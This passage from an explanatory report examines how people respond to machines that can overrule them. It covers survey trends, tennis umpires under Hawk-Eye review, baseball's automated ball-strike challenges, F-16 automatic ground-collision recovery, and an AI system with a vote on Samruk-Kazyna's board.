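| AI, with a human who checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Support for human-only decisions rose by more than seven percentage points, but two-thirds of respondents still wanted humans and AI to work together. Baumann and colleagues link the rise to the spread of generative AI, although other events in the 17 months between the surveys could have contributed. Answers depended heavily on the stakes. In 2023, about 40% wanted only humans to make the most serious decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner or stop a patient's therapy. Opinion may have changed again since 2023.

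None of the survey's four options let a machine overrule a person. The human has the last word in both shared arrangements, so the survey can't show how many people would accept an equal vote for an AI system. The teachers who ranked essays were divided on that question.

Wanting a human to decide is also different from wanting to decide oneself. Most people asked about diagnosis or loans will think of themselves as the patient or the applicant. A patient who wants a doctor to have the final say gains no control over the diagnosis. A doctor whom a machine overrules may have different views about who should have the final say.

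What people say in surveys may also not be a reliable guide to what they choose. Schaap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasts didn't predict whether they used the advice. Schaap said of an earlier experiment that people's objections to algorithms "suddenly fall away" in concrete situations, according to Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them*. His dating experiment suggests an exception, since participants still cared a great deal about having the final say.

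### Why a preference may not predict the feeling

Even a choice with real money at stake may not predict how a person feels when a machine overrules them. People who choose in advance judge the arrangement as a whole, but the machine overrules them one decision at a time, after they have formed a view.

Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, each worth 1 if correct. The person would get 80 right and the machine 90. Keeping the last word therefore costs 10 out of 90, a premium of about 11%. If the person hands over the last word, how often the machine overrules them depends on how far their mistakes overlap. At one extreme, the machine gets everything right that the person does, plus 10 more. It then overrules the person 10 times and is right every time. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in

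100 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 26

decisions, and the machine is wrong in eight of them. The premium is the same in both cases, but the second person goes through 26 reversals, including eight in which they were right. Someone deciding whether to hand over control could know both accuracy figures exactly and still have no idea which of these experiences to expect.

They also don't know how each decision will turn out. In the bridge experiment, people had no strong negative reaction to being outvoted when the team's choice proved better than their own. Someone who imagines being overruled may picture the times when they were right and expect to mind more than they will, or may picture only the machine's successes and expect to mind less than they will.

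Reactance may also depend on who handed over the decision. An employee whose manager gives an AI system the last word may resist more than someone who chose to give it up themselves, even if both would have given up the same amount to keep control.

Most experiments that measure what people would give up to keep control can't show whether those who value it most also feel its loss most, because those people keep it and only people who mind less are overruled. Researchers could instead ask everyone what they would give up to keep the last word, then give it to the machine for a randomly chosen half, regardless of their answers. They could then compare what people had offered with how much control they reported feeling each time the machine overruled them.

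## Umpires, pilots and boards under machines with authority

Some professionals already work under machines that can overrule them. A sports league, an air force or a shareholder usually decided to give the machine that authority, so it hardly mattered how much the professionals would have given up to keep the final say. People have recorded what these professionals do and whether they accept the machine, but have seldom asked whether the professionals feel submissive. The table compares four cases.

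| | Who sets the machine off | Is its decision final? | Who sees a reversal | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis line calls | A player who challenges | Yes, but the umpire may have to decide whether to replay the point | Players, crowd and television viewers | Number and kind of mistakes |
| Baseball pitches | The batter, pitcher or catcher | Yes | Players, crowd and television viewers | Share of challenged calls overturned |
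| Fighter jets near the ground | Nobody, because it acts by itself | It flies the jet clear, then returns control | At the time, often only the pilot | Pilots' trust |
| A company board | Nobody, because it votes as a member | Only if its vote tips the majority | The other directors | Attendance |

### Tennis umpires and the ball-tracking system

Hawk-Eye is a camera system that follows a tennis ball and estimates where it bounced, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. At first it only supplied pictures and data to broadcasters. In March 2006, top tournaments began to let players challenge line calls, and if Hawk-Eye's estimate contradicted the umpire's call, the estimate stood. Players had a fixed number of challenges per match, but successful challenges didn't count.

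*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares calls by umpires (including line judges) with and without this threat of reversal. It uses data from 698 men's matches, 109 from tournaments where Hawk-Eye only recorded the ball and 589 from tournaments where players could challenge calls.

The Hawk-Eye records gave the position of each bounce but not the umpire's call, so the researchers worked out the call from what happened next. If a ball landed out but its hitter won the point or play continued for at least three more strokes, an umpire had wrongly let it count. If every ball landed in but the last player to hit one lost the point, an umpire had wrongly called the last ball out. They then added official challenge records to find the mistakes that Hawk-Eye had corrected.

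Umpires might have tried harder once a machine could expose their mistakes, or relaxed because it would correct them. On balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8%, after adjustment for differences between matches. The fall was not statistically significant, so umpires may not have become more accurate, but there is no sign that they relaxed.

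The kind of mistake umpires made changed more clearly. When a ball landed within 20 millimetres of either side of the line, they called it "in" 42.8% of the time without review and 49.0% with it. The rate of wrong calls rose from about 25% to 33.5% for balls just outside the line and fell for balls just inside.

The rules gave umpires a reason to lean this way. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, which can't be restarted from the same position. If a player challenges the call successfully, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, often in front of an angry player. A wrong "in" call lets play continue and is easier to correct.

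Nearly all the matches without review were played before those with it, so something else may have changed between the two sets of tournaments. When the researchers kept only tournaments that appeared in both sets, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant, but they also had much less data.

Umpires who leaned towards "in" made their calls before anyone consulted Hawk-Eye, so they were not yielding to it. They seem to have changed their first judgement because a machine might overrule it later. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that people won't make the same choices if they think AI might overrule them. The experiments on yielding would not detect this kind of change, because they record what people do after a machine has disagreed.

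### What a reversal does to the next call

Almog and colleagues also found that umpires became more likely to call close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye overturned one of their "out" calls, and less likely to do so after it overturned an "in" call.

Having a call checked does not fully explain this shift. Calls shifted towards "in" by 11.5 percentage points more after a challenge overturned an "out" call than after a challenge confirmed one. The corresponding extra shift after an overturned "in" call was 6.7 points and narrowly missed significance. Players choose which calls to challenge, so reversals don't occur at random and the comparison is only suggestive.

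On average, umpires moved away from the kind of call the machine had just rejected, whereas reactance would have led them to stick to it. They may have wanted to avoid a second embarrassment, or they may have learned from the reversal to allow for a bias in how people see motion. People tend to see a moving object as further along its path than it is, so balls that land in can look out. If umpires were only learning from Hawk-Eye, they need not have felt controlled by it.

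### Putting a figure on being overruled

A 2025 version of the tennis paper also estimates the psychological penalty to umpires of being overruled, using a model in which paying attention takes effort. A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, an unchallenged mistake is worth 0, and a mistake that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth 1 + *c*, where *c* is the penalty for being caught. If *c* is 0, the umpire values an overturned mistake as much as a correct call, and if *c* is −1, no more than an unchallenged mistake.

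If players challenge a wrong call with probability *η*, the umpire's gain from getting the call right is

1 − *η*(1 + *c*).

Without review, *η* is 0 and the gain is 1. The paper estimates that, with review, players challenged about 45% of balls wrongly called out. An umpire who felt no penalty would then gain only 0.55 from getting such a call right, and should pay less attention.

Umpires did not become careless, which in the model implies a penalty. To match their accuracy before and after review, the gain must have risen to about 1.17, which requires *c* to be about −1.37. By this estimate, having Hawk-Eye overturn an "out" call was worse for the umpire than making a mistake nobody challenged. Almog and colleagues describe this as umpires caring 37% more about these mistakes. For wrong "in" calls, *c* was about −0.90, so an overturned call was about as bad as an unchallenged mistake.

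In the model, the penalty includes anything that kept umpires trying, including embarrassment, an angry player and the awkward decision about a replay. The model can't separate out how much of the penalty comes from being overruled by a machine, and no umpire in the study rated how a reversal felt.

The estimate also depends heavily on *η*. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that Hawk-Eye corrected only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Using that figure in place of the 45%, with nothing else changed, would raise the estimate from 37% to 78%. The revision leaves the estimate out of its main text and states that the design can't separate shame from other explanations, such as learning.

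Career worries are a less likely explanation than they might seem, because the men's tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires in those years. Good umpires do get assigned to later rounds, though, so their reputation matters. The longer-term threat to their jobs was real. When Wimbledon automated its line calls in 2025, it kept 80 former line judges as assistants with no say in the calls, according to City St George's' *You still cannot be serious!*

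### Baseball's first season of challenges

Major League Baseball began a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Under the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge that call. The machine's call then replaces the umpire's and appears on the stadium screens. Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps any it wins.

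The Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system overturned 54% of challenged calls over the regular season, according to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026). Baseball-Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which uses figures from partway through the season, shows that success depended on who challenged the call.

| Challenger | Challenges | Calls overturned |
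|---|---|---|
| Catcher | 2,296 | 59.4% |
| Batter | 2,064 | 47.4% |
| Pitcher | 92 | 34.8% |

Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so these rates don't mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. Three weeks into the season, players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls, or about four a game, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. With a similar overturn rate, the machine reversed about 1.4% of calls, or two a game. Umpires therefore kept nearly all of their actual control, and lost it mainly where a player was confident the umpire was wrong.

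Baseball's strike zone exists only as a definition. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* gives the version the machine uses, which is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For a batter six feet tall, that is from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The machine measures the pitch over the middle of the plate, so a pitch that is in the zone at the front of the plate but below it by the middle counts as a ball. Umpires who lose a challenge on such a pitch can tell themselves that the machine applied a different standard. Tennis umpires don't have this excuse because the lines they judge are painted on the court.

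Baseball could also help to explain the shift in tennis. Play usually pauses after a pitch that nobody hits, so officials can reverse the call without reconstructing a rally. If tennis umpires changed their calls only to avoid awkward replays, baseball umpires have little reason to favour either call. If umpires mainly want to avoid public reversals, those in baseball may favour whichever call the machine overturns less often. In the partial figures, the machine had turned 1,395 balls into strikes and 978 strikes into balls, which might encourage umpires to call more strikes. But that also depends on how many close pitches they had called each way, and we can't tell from overturn rates alone whether they have changed their calls.

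Reversals in baseball are far more public than those in the voting experiments, where participants are usually anonymous and go home afterwards. Five days into the season, Bleacher Report's *MLB ABS Stats for Umpires with Highest Overturn Rate Revealed* (2026) named the umpires with the worst records, led by one who had all seven of his challenged calls overturned. ESPN's *2026 MLB ABS challenge system tracker* (2026) ranks umpires alongside players and teams.

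Such early rankings can be unfair. If each challenged call has a 54% chance of reversal, an umpire who faces seven challenges will lose them all about once in 75 times. That is unlikely for any one umpire but not very surprising among dozens. A participant in the bridge experiment who lost seven votes in a row might feel unlucky or incompetent, but wouldn't be named at the top of a ranking the next morning.

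People may get used to reversals. CBS Sports describes crowds cheering successful challenges on the opening weekend and treating them as routine three weeks later. Umpires may not have adjusted as quickly. Teams also challenged them more often in the playoffs, and batters won more of their challenges, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

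Coverage of the season concentrates on overturn rates and tactics, and includes much less about what umpires thought. Of two umpires with the same overturn rate, one may feel humiliated by a reversal and the other relieved that a mistake did not decide the game.

### Fighter pilots and automatic recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began using it routinely on F-16s in 2014. Other collision-avoidance systems only recommend manoeuvres, which pilots sometimes deliberately ignore, but Auto-GCAS acts without waiting for the pilot's approval. It takes over the whole task at once, unlike the simulated autopilot that took over a heading change step by step.

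The best-known successes of the F-16's ground-collision software involve pilots who had made no judgement for it to overrule. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada, about six months apart, from the forces of a manoeuvre. Each time, the software took the controls and saved the pilot. The same reasoning applies to a conscious pilot who hasn't noticed the ground approaching.

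The clearest case of overruling is a nuisance activation. A pilot flies low on purpose, knows where the ground is and intends to pull up in a moment, but the system needlessly pulls up first.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* puts preventing needless activations ahead of recovering the aircraft, even though the system is meant to save lives. The rarity of crashes helps to explain this priority. Suppose a jet is about to crash on one flight in 100,000, and the system activates needlessly on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would then experience 100 needless activations for every save. Those who came to distrust the system might switch it off and lose its protection.

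To help work out what counts as a nuisance, the engineers used a recovery system that pilots activated themselves. If Auto-GCAS acts only after a competent pilot would already have pulled up, it will rarely overrule one who is in control. Because the designers tried to keep such overruling rare, the system's good reception is weak evidence that pilots don't mind being overruled by machines.

Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues have studied pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS since its development. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) examined how culture, organisation and the system's abilities influenced that trust. Test pilots' trust depended partly on how well engineers had removed nuisance activations. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year of a longer study, in which the researchers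 interviewed F-16 pilots about their trust in the system. In a separate survey of 142 operational pilots, those who considered the system useful also tended to report using it.

News of saves may increase trust among pilots who have never experienced one. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base says the system received good press when the Air Force credited it with its first save, of an F-16 over Syria, and that researchers hoped to see more such articles. But this news gives pilots a one-sided sample, because a needless pull-up over a training range is unlikely to be reported. The researchers' stated aim was to calibrate trust, meaning to match it to the system's reliability, and for that pilots would need to hear about needless pull-ups too.

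Trust is also different from feeling in control. A pilot may be sure that the system would save their life and still feel controlled when it interrupts a low pass they had judged correctly. Like the advantageous votes in the bridge experiment, a save reveals little about how people react to being wrongly overruled, because it is about the best outcome an intervention can have. Interviews with pilots straight after a nuisance activation would reveal much more.

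### An AI system with a seat on a board

Of the four cases, the board is most like the bridge team, because its members vote. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors "with voting rights". The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI on a pilot basis on 26 September 2025.

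The reports of a voting seat are therefore correct, at least formally. Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that the vote covers strategic, financial and governance decisions. The board can, for example, approve large bond issues and purchases of major stakes in other companies. An AI "observer" on the board of International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi has a smaller role, analysing discussions and offering recommendations.

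SKAI's legal position is doubtful. Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) points out that Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund relies on a separate law that lets its shareholder elect the board, but Unicase notes that this law doesn't specify who is eligible.

It is also unclear how SKAI votes in practice. Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee meetings, where directors send in ballots. SKAI can't sign a ballot, so a person would have to sign for it. People also have to upload its documents and set up its part in meetings. A director outvoted because of SKAI's vote might reasonably wonder whether the software or its operators had overruled them.

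There is no public sign that SKAI has overruled anyone. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* says it took part in six of seven meetings in 2025, but attendance doesn't show how it voted or whether its vote mattered. The fund's account of the first of these meetings, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), says SKAI reported a 75% rise in support for domestic producers, but doesn't mention a vote. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, the fund describes SKAI as a platform for analysing past decisions and investments. Fergana, a news agency, asked whether SKAI's appointment was just a publicity stunt.

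One vote among several gives SKAI little power to overrule people in any case. The board decides by simple majority, and for most of SKAI's first three months it had six human directors. SKAI's vote was pivotal only if they split three against three. If each director independently supported a proposal with probability *p*, the chance of that would be

20*p*³(1 − *p*)³.

The chance would be 31% if directors voted by tossing coins, but boards usually agree on most of their business. With *p* at 0.95, it falls to 0.2%, or about one decision in 470. This is only a rough guide, because directors influence one another. Still, at about four decisions a meeting, SKAI could easily have attended every meeting without affecting a result. If it did affect one, three human colleagues would also have voted against the losing directors, just as one human colleague voted against each outvoted teacher in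 the essay-ranking committees.

The board's human hierarchy may also matter more to its members than SKAI does. The prime minister chairs the board, and some directors may hesitate to oppose him. A director who feels unable to object might be responding to his authority rather than to the software.

The fund has published no evidence of how its human directors feel about sharing votes with SKAI. The directors assessed the board's performance positively in a 2025 questionnaire, but it covered 2024, before SKAI joined, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. An independent consultant assesses the board at least once every three years, and could ask directors whether SKAI's vote had ever decided a matter against them and how much control they felt they had afterwards. Directors might answer more freely in confidence, since the government that elected them also elected SKAI.
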